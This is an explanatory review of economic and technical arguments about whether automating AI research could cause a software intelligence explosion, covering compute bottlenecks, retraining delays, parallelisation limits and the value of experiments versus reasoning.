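Ideas get harder to find, so total research output has to keep growing just to maintain the pace of progress. If a laboratory doubles its accumulated research effort, the resulting improvements must more than double its research output for progress to accelerate. That requires more than twice as much AI labour. If efficiency improves too slowly, better capability only spreads the same chips across more tasks. The cap from the table must also more than double, because otherwise the extra AI labour sits idle until people finish their tasks. A software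 intelligence explosion therefore needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough, and the slower of the two eventually limits the rate of progress.

The cap rises faster than the human share of the work falls. At σ = 0.61, the cap doubles when the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by 24%, compared with half at σ near 0. In this model, AI never takes over the last human task, but research can still accelerate without limit as long as the human share shrinks towards zero quickly enough, so Clancy's conclusion holds only if automation stalls.

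Tadepalli measures capability with METR's time horizons, which had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to greater computing power, which doesn't count when the stock of chips is fixed. Using the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's collection, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. For efficiency, Tadepalli averages four estimates of how quickly the computing AI needs for the same result falls, and gets a gain of roughly 2.5-fold per year. The research staff of frontier companies grew almost as fast.

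The results are returns, like r in the growth equation, and each has to exceed 1. The central estimate for capability is 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), which means each doubling of cumulative research effort would raise the cap about 11-fold. The central estimate for efficiency is 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52), so each doubling of effort would raise efficiency about 2.1-fold. A 6% reduction in the efficiency estimate would bring it down to the threshold of 1.

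Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them. In 37%, slow efficiency gains alone prevented an explosion, and in 7%, slow capability gains alone did. Neither condition held in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, since the ranges were chosen to cover the published evidence and the data are poor. The four efficiency estimates range from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year. Explosions occurred in 0% of simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency gains and 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

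On these numbers, the tasks AI can't do are not the main obstacle. Even at σ = 0, the central estimate for capability would be about 1.35, still above the threshold. But this assumes that the human share keeps shrinking at a constant rate for as long as progress continues, and there is little evidence that it will. Only 15 of the 96 tasks take longer than four hours, and none takes longer than 18.5. When Tadepalli includes all tasks longer than an hour in the same calculation, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 30% of the remaining work instead of 60%.

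Tadepalli also ranks tasks only by length, assuming that AI can do everything shorter than its time horizon and nothing longer. Real abilities are more uneven, and some judgments that companies still leave to people, such as choosing a research direction, may take only an afternoon. If judgments that AI doesn't learn to make are a fixed part of research, longer time horizons won't reduce the human share to zero.

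Some of what the model leaves out could make an explosion more likely. It would treat an AI that chose research directions better than any person as only a more efficient worker, although several forecasts give such superhuman judgment a central role. But the model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which Tadepalli describes as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

### Sectors that speed one another up

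Better AI can help engineers design chips, better chips speed up AI research, and a richer economy can fund more chip development and AI research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a network of sectors in which research in one raises the productivity of research in others. In their model, growth becomes explosive if these links, together with the extra research funding that higher output provides, are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

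A loop that would fade on its own can therefore keep going if other loops add to it. Suppose, for illustration, that doubling research effort in either software or hardware improves quality by 0.8 of a doubling in that field and 0.3 of a doubling in the other. Neither field could sustain an acceleration alone. But if effort doubles in both, quality in each improves by 1.1 doublings, which is more than enough to keep both accelerating.

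Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, in which AI automates all software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors. Output in the model becomes infinite within six years, a result called a singularity. Real output cannot become infinite, so the six years are better read as an estimate of when growth would become too fast for the model to describe.

The 5% is surprisingly low, because it means growth would explode even if most physical work still depended on people. But the simulation assumes that AI has already taken over all software research, so no human task is left to slow down the most important sector. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) review economic models and conclude that automating research may not transform growth unless machines can also do production work, whereas fully automating production would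 raise growth dramatically even without automated research.

Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks within sectors don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads fast enough. Tadepalli's capability condition has the same form, and Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario also ends in explosive growth once machines have taken over the weak links. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how fast automation proceeds. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses have automated about 1.7% of their remaining human tasks each year since 1950, and that the computer industry has automated 4.2% a year since 1987. Tadepalli's central figures imply that software progress alone removes more than two thirds of the remaining human work in AI research every year.

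Those rates aren't directly comparable. Jones and Tonetti estimate what firms actually automated, in industries full of physical work, while Tadepalli infers what AI could do from its performance on tests. Companies usually take time to reorganise around a new ability, and METR's tasks are tidier than ordinary research. Even so, the rates are so far apart that AI research could be automated many times more slowly than Tadepalli estimates and still far faster than the rest of the economy.

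### What if some tasks always need people?

If a fixed share of essential tasks can never be automated and σ is below 1, explosive growth must eventually end in all of these models. Jones and Tonetti calculate that growth would settle at the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which they assume is 0.5% a year. Faster automation would not prevent this, because the share of tasks left to people would stop shrinking.

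However, research output could grow a great deal before the human tasks limit it. Suppose people always have to do 5% of AI research. With unlimited AI labour and everyone working on that 5%, research output could still rise 20-fold at σ near 0, 72-fold at σ = 0.3, and about 2,200-fold at σ = 0.61. In the 17-month example of a software intelligence explosion, research labour grows about 500-fold. Research output could grow that much under the 2,200-fold cap, but at the two lower values of σ the human tasks would stop it well short of 500-fold. So σ matters a great deal if the human share stops shrinking, though it makes little difference otherwise.

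It is hard to name research tasks that must always be done by people. Trammell and Korinek mention several kinds of work in which people might remain in demand after full automation, including childcare, sport, religious services and the oversight of AI. Most of these are not part of AI research, but oversight is. If a law or a company's own rules required people to approve every major change to a model, approval would slow research for as long as the requirement lasted, however good AI became. Companies racing each other would have a strong incentive to make approval quicker.

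Programmers displaced by AI can help with the remaining human judgments, but they can't remove physical bottlenecks such as chip factory capacity or the speed at which cells grow. For a fixed stock of equipment, the relevant rows of the table are therefore the ones in which people don't move to other tasks. If AI takes over 90% of a process by cost and the other 10% is equipment that nobody can add to, output doesn't rise at all at σ near 0, and rises only 2.7-fold at σ = 0.3. A six-year explosion that relied on better chips would also have to include the years needed to build and equip the plants that make them.

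Equipment doesn't have to stay fixed, though, because people and machines can build more of it. Natural resources are the clearest example of something they can't make more of, but Trammell and Korinek doubt that these will stop growth soon. Resources account for less than 5% of the economy's income, and humanity uses energy at less than 1/5,000 of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. If land had a 5% share of income and σ were exactly 1, fully automating production would still raise the long-run growth rate more than tenfold, though growth would be steady instead of accelerating forever. At a lower σ, a fixed resource would eventually stop growth, though the economy might first become many times larger.

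## Can AI research inside a data centre avoid these limits?

Most AI research happens on computers, so in fast-takeoff models it avoids the delays that hold back medicine and manufacturing. Researchers still have to wait for experiments on language models to finish, and each experiment uses chips that the company could have used for something else. Even millions of automated researchers at one company would have to share the same stock of chips.

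AI researchers raised computing power as a possible limit in 11 of the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and data in 5. Some saw the shortage as an engineering challenge, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth. Two said the hard part of research is validation, because AI can easily produce lots of ideas but someone has to tell the good ones from the bad. If each idea has to be tested with an experiment, adding researchers mostly lengthens the wait for chips.

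### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing power. They use a version of the growth equation in which research effort depends on both:

dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × F(K, L)^λ

K is the computing power available for experiments, L is research labour, F is the research effort they produce together, and θ is a constant. The elasticity of substitution, σ, now describes how easily labour can replace experiments. In a software intelligence explosion, L multiplies while K stays fixed.

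If σ is above 1, research effort keeps growing with labour, and an explosion requires only that λ exceed β, as before. If σ is exactly 1, λ is multiplied by labour's share of research inputs, so the condition is harder to meet. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and progress could accelerate indefinitely only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then have been enough to cause an explosion.

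Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how much computing and how many researchers AI companies paid for. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily replace researchers with computing should therefore use far more computing per researcher, while a company that can't should hardly change the ratio. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Staff numbers came from a business database, pay from company accounts and job sites, and computing prices from the cost of renting chips.

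The study estimated σ at 2.58 when it counted raw computing power, which makes labour and computing good substitutes. The estimate fell to −0.10 when it counted experiments instead, assuming that a useful experiment has to grow in proportion to the largest models. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

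The two estimates are so far apart because they rest on different explanations for the same purchases. Computing became cheaper, but frontier models grew so fast that the price of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages. If companies bought more computing because its price had fallen, they could presumably use more labour instead when chips are scarce. But if they bought it because larger models required larger experiments, automated researchers would have little choice but to use more computing too.

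The result depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace computing in research. If each accounts for half of research costs, and labour increases 100-fold while the chips stay fixed, research effort would rise about 35-fold at a σ of 2.58 and not at all at a σ of zero.

Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu's only data on research computing was a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year, which amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run never changed. They concede that the second estimate could be badly wrong if that number did change. The first estimate uses better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of frontier training runs to the analysis should have made no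 difference. Instead, it reversed the conclusion.

Both results hold in most of their checks. Using only DeepMind, which has the best data on pay, gives estimates of 2.30 and −0.01. But a different way of calculating computing prices lowers the first estimate to 0.89, below the threshold of 1. Whitfill and Wu call this result qualitatively similar, which understates the difference. Still, an estimate of 0.89 implies a much milder limit than an estimate of zero. With equal cost shares, the same 100-fold rise in labour would raise research effort about sevenfold, and the eventual ceiling would be more than 300-fold.

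If useful experiments have to grow with frontier models, an explosion is also less likely than Tadepalli's simulations suggest, because the simulations leave out this constraint.

### Improvements that work only at large scale

Small experiments are enough for some discoveries. An improvement that makes every model twice as efficient to train will show up as clearly in a small model as in a large one. But some improvements greatly help large models and barely help small ones, so researchers who can run only small experiments may overlook them.

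In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made language model training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where those gains came from. They took a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and replaced its newer components with older ones. Then they measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same performance.

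Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, the tested changes, including the switch to the transformer from an older design called the LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold gain at small scale. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so even the small improvements partly overlapped. With published estimates for untested improvements included, the total was still under 100-fold.

The rest of the gain seems to depend on size. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. They extrapolate that switching to an early transformer gave a 352-fold gain at the amount of computing used for notable models in 2023. A better balance between model size and training data gave another 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the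 3,360-fold total gain they can account for.

This is a long extrapolation, because the study's largest transformer had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), thousands of times fewer than frontier models had by 2023. The result is sensitive to how quickly LSTMs improve with size, and the study leaves out reinforcement learning and everything discovered after 2023. Its estimate is also 6.5 times smaller than the one it was meant to explain. But the direct comparison between small models is good evidence that at least one major breakthrough became more valuable with scale.

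If this pattern is typical, past progress is a misleading guide to what would happen with fixed chips. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares progress under growing and fixed computing power, using figures from the same research. Training efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025, while companies kept increasing their computing power. It would have doubled only about every 13 months if training runs had stayed at a modest fixed size, and nearly all of that improvement would have come from the transformer. This supports Chan and colleagues' suspicion that growing computing power inflated the estimates of r.

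The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which design is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same design. Their efficiency advantage grows by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but doesn't grow compared with a standard transformer. A researcher who measures against an old design could therefore record rapid algorithmic progress every year even if nobody had discovered anything new.

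Small experiment budgets would also make breakthroughs harder to recognise, a problem James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). If 20 million automated researchers equally shared the computing that 2,000 people use for experiments today, each would have one ten-thousandth of what each person has now. An idea as good as the transformer might look like a minor improvement in experiments that small, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some valuable algorithms could even make small models worse. A company could instead have thousands of AI researchers plan each large experiment together, but it would then test far fewer ideas than it has researchers.

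Forethought points out that the same evidence can support the opposite conclusion. If each increase in scale makes new kinds of algorithm useful, an explosion that began with much larger training runs than today's might yield many improvements that nobody can detect yet. That is possible, but it depends on undiscovered algorithms, whereas the estimate of slower progress at fixed scale is at least based on real ones.

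### Getting more out of the same chips

Researchers rarely test an idea on a full-sized model. If a result from a model a thousandth of the size carries over, a company can run a thousand experiments with the compute needed for one frontier training run. Whitfill and Wu include this in their model and show that a constant ability to extrapolate lets the company start with more experiments but doesn't remove the ceiling on progress. To escape the ceiling, automated researchers would have to keep getting better at using small models to predict how large ones will perform.

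Chan and colleagues note that people can already extrapolate from very small models, citing two well-known studies of how performance improves with scale. Those studies also show how extrapolation can go wrong. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using extra computing mainly for larger models and less for additional data. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow equally. Later research traced the disagreement partly to the small models in the 2020 study. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that following the older advice would have wasted less than a factor of ten in computing across much of the range that companies use, so the error was substantial, but the small models had still given useful guidance.

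Better planning could save chips too. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Tom Davidson called slow and expensive experiments the strongest objection to very rapid software progress, but not a decisive one. With abundant AI labour, a company could catch subtle bugs before an experiment starts, watch it constantly, stop it as soon as the answer is clear and spend weeks analysing the result. These savings are limited, because a company that wastes half its experiments can at most double the number of useful ones by eliminating that waste.

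Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for each experiment, but they also make the next frontier model more capable. If the models used in experiments have to improve at the same rate, an AI company can run no more experiments than before. It could use an efficiency gain to run more experiments instead of training a stronger model, but progress would be slower in the meantime.

Improving models after their main training is a more promising way around the problem. Without retraining a model, developers can give it better tools, instructions or software for managing long tasks. Fine-tuning often takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, and many of these improvements need no large experiments. Davidson says that a single such improvement can raise performance in a particular area as much as using five times the training compute would, and sometimes more than using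 twenty times as much.

Reinforcement learning may be an exception. Forethought expects it to work much better at large scale, because a model has to succeed at a task occasionally before training can reward the success. Small models also seem to stop improving earlier. Nobody has measured this effect of scale as carefully as the transformer's advantage, and doing so would be hard because reinforcement learning follows several other stages of training that also affect the result.

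AI companies could answer many of these questions from their own records. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. Until someone publishes such figures, limited computing power remains the most serious objection to a software intelligence explosion, because it could stop the acceleration altogether and there isn't enough public evidence to tell whether it would.

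### How many researchers can work at once?

If ten experiments take a week each and each depends on the one before, they will take ten weeks in total, even with unlimited chips and researchers. The growth equation allows for some crowding through λ, but it assumes that every doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, so enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this can't be right. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

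A company that builds a second identical factory can make twice as many robots, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if the company can divide the work into different useful parts, do them at the same time and combine the results. Trammell calls whatever makes this possible "parallelization technology". One example is software that coordinates teams of AI agents. In Trammell's model, progress depends on the number of researchers or on parallelization technology, whichever is scarcer.

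What happens after full automation then depends on how quickly that technology improves:

- If it improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the standard model's conclusions hold.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than AI technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

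This weakens the evidence from r, because an r above 1 would no longer be enough to predict an explosion, though an r below 1 would still rule one out. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, which would explain why we can learn so little about the other limit from historical data. Chan and colleagues add that economists have mostly tested these growth models on technologies improving by a few per cent a year, far more slowly than AI would improve in an intelligence explosion.

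Automated researchers should be much easier to coordinate than people. They can share code and experiment records immediately, and a new copy needs no years of training. Trammell therefore expects far more of them to be able to work together usefully, though the number would still be finite. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers could eventually build more varied AI teams, and smarter AI researchers could speed up progress even if their number did not grow.

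Trammell proposes an experiment to measure the limit. Researchers would give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT more efficient to train. They would then compare how much each group achieved in a fixed period. Because every group would start from the same point, the comparison would separate the effects of crowding from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. It could show when extra agents begin to duplicate each other's work, and whether better coordination tools delay that point.

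The experiment would be relatively cheap and far better than guessing. But NanoGPT trains quickly, so the experiment would reveal more about coordination than about how long frontier experiments take. Adding chips lets researchers run more experiments in parallel, but each still contains calculations that can't start until earlier ones finish. Trammell notes that shortening the experiments requires faster chips or other technological advances.

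### Waiting for training runs

The longest wait in AI research is usually the training of a new frontier model, which can take three months or more. Researchers can keep improving algorithms in the meantime, but if an improvement works only in a newly trained model, the automated researchers don't benefit from it until that model's training ends.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would slow the acceleration. A company that doubles its training efficiency can use the gain to train a stronger model, or to train an equally good model in half the time. Under Forethought's central assumptions, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. If training also has to become twice as fast, the company needs a sixth doubling. Acceleration therefore continues but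 takes about 20% longer.

The proportional delay is larger when progress accelerates faster. In the 17-month example of a software intelligence explosion, the pace doubles after only about 2.6 doublings of software. If it took one more doubling to allow for shorter training runs, and everything else stayed the same, the 17 months would lengthen to about 23.

This calculation assumes that training runs become shorter gradually as progress speeds up. Forethought also built a simple model of a more sudden change, in which AI takes over all AI research while software is improving about ten times as fast as it does today and training runs are still long. The table gives the number of months until software quality in the model becomes infinite. (The last row also assumes faster progress at the start.)

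| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, 30-day first run | Retraining, 100-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Forethought estimates that, with training runs of today's length, retraining would make an intelligence explosion take more than three times as long. It concludes that the explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless companies shorten their training runs beforehand or make large improvements that don't require retraining. Forethought describes these results as rough, and they depend on being able to spread training across enough chips. If that isn't possible, the delay could be much longer.

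When algorithms are improving very quickly, companies would have a strong incentive to accept a slightly worse model sooner. Davidson gives the example of a company whose algorithms have become 10,000 times as efficient. If it trains its next model for one month instead of three, it still gets about a 3,300-fold improvement in effective computing.

### Can the feedback loop reach infinity?

A training run is only one part of the loop in which AI improves AI. Ord argues that whether growth can become infinite depends more on the generation time, which is how long the whole loop takes, than on the size of each improvement.

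Ord proves that AI ability can reach a singularity, becoming infinite by a finite date, only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times must add up to a finite total, even after infinitely many rounds. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps.
- The improvements must add up without limit. Ord calls this the boundlessness condition.

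In the model, a singularity is certain if both conditions hold and impossible if either fails, however strongly the other holds. For example, suppose successive rounds take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Their total length grows without limit, so the loop can't complete infinitely many rounds by any date. Even enormous improvements in each round would not produce a singularity. If the rounds shrank slightly faster, even small and diminishing improvements could be enough.

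An example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985 meets both conditions. Suppose AI systems do the research that doubles the speed of computers, and then run on the faster computers themselves. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

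and after four years computing speed is infinite. (Real chips would also take years to manufacture, which the example ignores.)

Now suppose no step can take less than three months, however fast the researchers think. The first four steps still take 45 months in total, but every later step takes three months.

| Time since the start | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
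| 2 years | 2× | 2× |
| 3 years | 4× | 4× |
| 3 years 9 months | 16× | 16× |
| 4 years | infinite | 32× |
| 5 years | – | 512× |
| 6 years | – | 8,192× |

The minimum has no effect for almost four years. Growth then settles at 16-fold a year instead of becoming infinite. Any other minimum, even one second, would also prevent a singularity, though growth would continue much further before the minimum took effect.

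Growth can still be faster than exponential, while remaining finite at every point, if each generation multiplies ability by a larger factor than the last. If successive three-month generations multiplied ability by 2, 4, 8 and 16, it would rise about 1,000-fold in the first year and, if the pattern continued, about 67-million-fold in the second.

A minimum generation time has a smaller effect on the 17-month example. Suppose automated researchers improve software continuously, but benefit from their own improvements only when a new generation arrives, every three months. With the same values of λ and β, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 27 months instead of 17. This delay is substantial, but the takeoff in abilities is still fast.

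Some loops are much shorter than three months. An AI agent might take seconds to redesign the software that manages its work, whereas improving a model's main training takes months. Ord doubts that the quickest loops can cause an explosion by themselves, because each improves only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. An agent that keeps rewriting its management software without changing the underlying model will probably soon run out of useful changes.

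Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could plausibly pass through several phases. Progress would begin at the speed of human research, then accelerate as automation shortened the loop. Once the loop could get no shorter, growth would continue at a steady but much higher rate, then eventually level off as AI approached some limit on its abilities.

The theorem is a good reason not to trust dates calculated from the point where a curve goes to infinity. It is a much weaker argument against fast takeoff, because hardly anyone expects AI ability to become infinite. Ord points out that if automation made AI research only ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, the world would still get a decade of AI progress every year. Companies would have about five weeks, instead of a year, to test and correct each system, and governments would have the same five weeks to respond to it.

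## How much can intelligence replace physical experiments?

Even with a rapid software intelligence explosion, medicine and manufacturing could change slowly unless better reasoning can replace much of the physical testing they need.

Quinn (2026), in *sensor-actuator bandwidth is an undertheorized crux about takeoff dynamics*, compares two actions an AI agent can take. It can compile a program and get detailed error messages within milliseconds, or it can hire someone to order a protein from a synthesis laboratory, which takes far longer.

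Some early warnings about fast takeoff predicted that only seconds would pass between the first general AI and "grey goo", a swarm of self-replicating machines that consumes everything. Quinn points out that this would require the AI to get nanotechnology right at the first attempt. A less able AI might also succeed, but only after a lot of trial and error. People who agree about the growth equation can therefore still disagree about takeoff, because they differ on how much trial and error a science needs. Quinn complains that philosophers of science have made little progress in measuring this.

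The time a test takes also varies enormously within medicine. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Hendrik Luuk, 2026) gives rough times for developing a drug: days to weeks to make a molecule, weeks to months to test whether it is toxic, years for clinical trials, and decades to observe long-term effects. The table shows how many tests a researcher could run in sequence over ten years at some illustrative speeds.

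| Test | Time per test | Tests in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling a small program | 0.1 seconds | 3 billion |
| Growing cells | 1 week | 520 |
| Animal experiment | 3 months | 40 |
| Clinical trial | 3 years | 3 |

### What Archimedes could not have known

Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, argues that a lack of evidence would limit even a superintelligence. Archimedes discovered the law of the lever and came close to inventing integral calculus, so he was presumably about as clever as Einstein. But he did not discover relativity, and Luuk thinks this was because he lacked the knowledge it builds on. If prehistoric knowledge is step 0 and relativity is step 1,000, Luuk puts Archimedes at about step 150, Leibniz at 600 and Einstein at 950. Nobody could have gone from Archimedes' step to relativity in one lifetime. Luuk concludes that a superintelligence that knew only classical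 mechanics could not deduce quantum field theory without experimental results to guide it.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because Archimedes lacked some things that people later discovered by thinking. Two examples from Luuk's list are algebraic notation and calculus, which a million fast-thinking copies of Archimedes might have invented without experiments. But thinking alone could not have given them Tycho Brahe's planetary observations or the result of the Michelson–Morley experiment, which found no sign that the Earth's motion affects the speed of light. Luuk also asks why Archimedes never proved Fermat's Last Theorem, but elsewhere accepts mathematics as an exception. The argument works for physics and biology, where the missing steps include measurements.

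Today's AI also starts with far more evidence than Archimedes had, since it can read most of what scientists have published. How much it can discover without new experiments therefore depends heavily on how many discoveries follow from known results that nobody has put together.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and used to be a biologist, writes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that he thinks hundreds of discoveries in biology could be made if scientists were smarter. He suggests considering the "marginal returns to intelligence" by asking how much and how soon being smarter helps with a task when other inputs are scarce.

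Amodei thinks five things limit the returns to intelligence: the speed of the outside world, missing data, the unpredictability of some systems, the laws of physics, and human constraints such as regulation. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of ingenious theories but too little data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

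He is much more optimistic about biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries seem to have come later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but it took them another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes.

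The CRISPR example is less clear than Amodei suggests. In the 1980s, biologists had only noticed odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA, and it took an experiment in 2007 to show that these were part of an immune system. Better reasoners might have suspected this and done the experiment in 1990, saving many years, but they would still have needed the experiment.

### Three frames of a falling apple

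Yudkowsky thinks people badly underestimate how much a good enough reasoner could learn from a little data. His story *That Alien Message* (2008) imagines a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to flicker, sending a binary message at one bit per second. The first part lasts a month and a half and contains about 4 million bits, and the next arrives ten years later. People work out that each part is a picture of objects in five-dimensional space, and they begin to infer the physics of that world from the first few pictures. The senders turn out to be rather slow aliens who are running our universe on a computer. People plan for half a billion years, which is only three days for the aliens since they began to communicate, and then trick one of them into mixing some vials, which produces nanomachines.

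Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, as one hypothesis under consideration, by the third frame of a falling apple. There is a mathematical limit on how much can be learned from evidence, since one bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But twenty perfectly informative bits are enough to pick out one hypothesis from a million equally likely ones, and a single webcam frame contains millions of bits.

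The computational physicist who writes as titotal replied that most of those bits would contain almost no information about gravity. The first few frames might show that objects exist in three dimensions and that the apple accelerates, but frame 2,001 adds hardly anything to the 2,000 before it. The apple also seems to be poor evidence for Newton's law that all masses attract each other, because two falling apples move towards the ground at the same rate and not visibly towards each other. At half a metre apart, the attraction between them is a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. When Henry Cavendish measured such a force in the 1790s, he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicately balanced rod and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

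Evidence that favours general relativity over Newton's theory is even harder to get. Newton's theory gets the slow turning of Mercury's orbit wrong by about a hundredth of a degree per century. Astronomers also had to photograph stars during an eclipse to find that the sun bends passing light by about a two-thousandth of a degree. Neither effect would show up in a video of an apple. titotal also admits that the post's pictures of an apple and grass are computer graphics. The programs that made them contained neither theory, so a reasoner that confidently deduced relativity from the pictures would have been wrong about the world they came from.

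titotal is answering a stronger claim than the one Yudkowsky made, since Yudkowsky allowed that Newton's theory might still look more likely at that point. I think titotal is right about what matters for takeoff, though. Thinking of the correct theory is not much use if a thousand others fit the evidence equally well and the next step depends on which is true. The story itself relies on experiments too. The humans read the aliens' physics papers, and learn more from the experiments in them than the aliens did.

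However, titotal agrees that an AI with all of humanity's experimental results could have worked out the laws of physics far faster than people did. Nobody expects a real superintelligence to have only three frames of video. The remaining disagreement is about questions that past experiments haven't covered, such as how an untried drug behaves in the human body.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom takes a position close to Yudkowsky's, arguing that a superintelligence could infer a great deal from little evidence, or even none. Luuk replies that ideas reached by reasoning became knowledge only once experiments had confirmed them. For example, physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012.

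The reply is partly true by definition, because Luuk counts a hypothesis as knowledge only if it has passed an experiment. But people often act on ideas that nobody has tested directly. Engineers, for example, don't build a trial copy of every bridge, because they trust the theory and the tests that support it. The Higgs example also reflects the time it took to build a powerful enough accelerator more than the speed of testing.

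### A model of choosing what to test

Luuk also tries to calculate how much good judgment can speed up research. In this model, a researcher has a pool of ideas and tests them one at a time. A fraction r_p of them are productive. (This is unrelated to r, the returns to research effort.) With probability b, the researcher recognises the best productive idea and tests it. Otherwise they pick an idea at random, which works with probability r_p. The chance that any one test succeeds is therefore

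b + (1 − b) × r_p

At b = 0 the researcher is guessing, and at b = 1 they never waste a test. Suppose one idea in ten is productive. Someone with b = 0.1 succeeds on 19% of tests, and an AI with b = 0.9 succeeds on 91%, so the AI makes progress 4.8 times as fast. If a project needs fifty successes in sequence, it takes this long on average:

| | One month per test | One minute per test |
|---|---|---|
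| b = 0.1 | 22 years | 4.4 hours |
| b = 0.9 | 4.6 years | 55 minutes |
| b = 1 | 4.2 years | 50 minutes |

In the first column, good judgment saves more than 17 years, almost all of it by avoiding tests of bad ideas. Once the AI rarely tests a bad idea, more intelligence saves very little time, because the fifty necessary tests still take fifty months, or about four years.

The AI's advantage also depends on how rare good ideas are. It is only 1.7 times as fast as the person if half of the ideas are good, but 8.3 times as fast if one in a hundred is. As good ideas become rarer, the ratio approaches 0.9/0.1, or nine, which Luuk presents as a ceiling no matter how hard the problem is.

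### What the simulations add

Luuk then simulated a more complicated version. Each simulated world has 100 real ideas, some of which a researcher can test only after confirming others, and the value of an idea depends on which others the researcher has already adopted. Most worlds also contain up to nine useless ideas for every real one. A test takes 1 unit of time in the digital worlds and 100 in the physical ones. Luuk ran each case 100 times and recorded how long the researcher took to make every improvement they could find. The table gives the average times for four of the scenarios.

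| Scenario | b = 0.1 | b = 0.9 | b = 1 | Gain from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge in place, no useless ideas added | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8× |
| Most knowledge in place, three useless ideas per real one | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5× |
| Little knowledge, digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6× |
| Little knowledge, physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9× |

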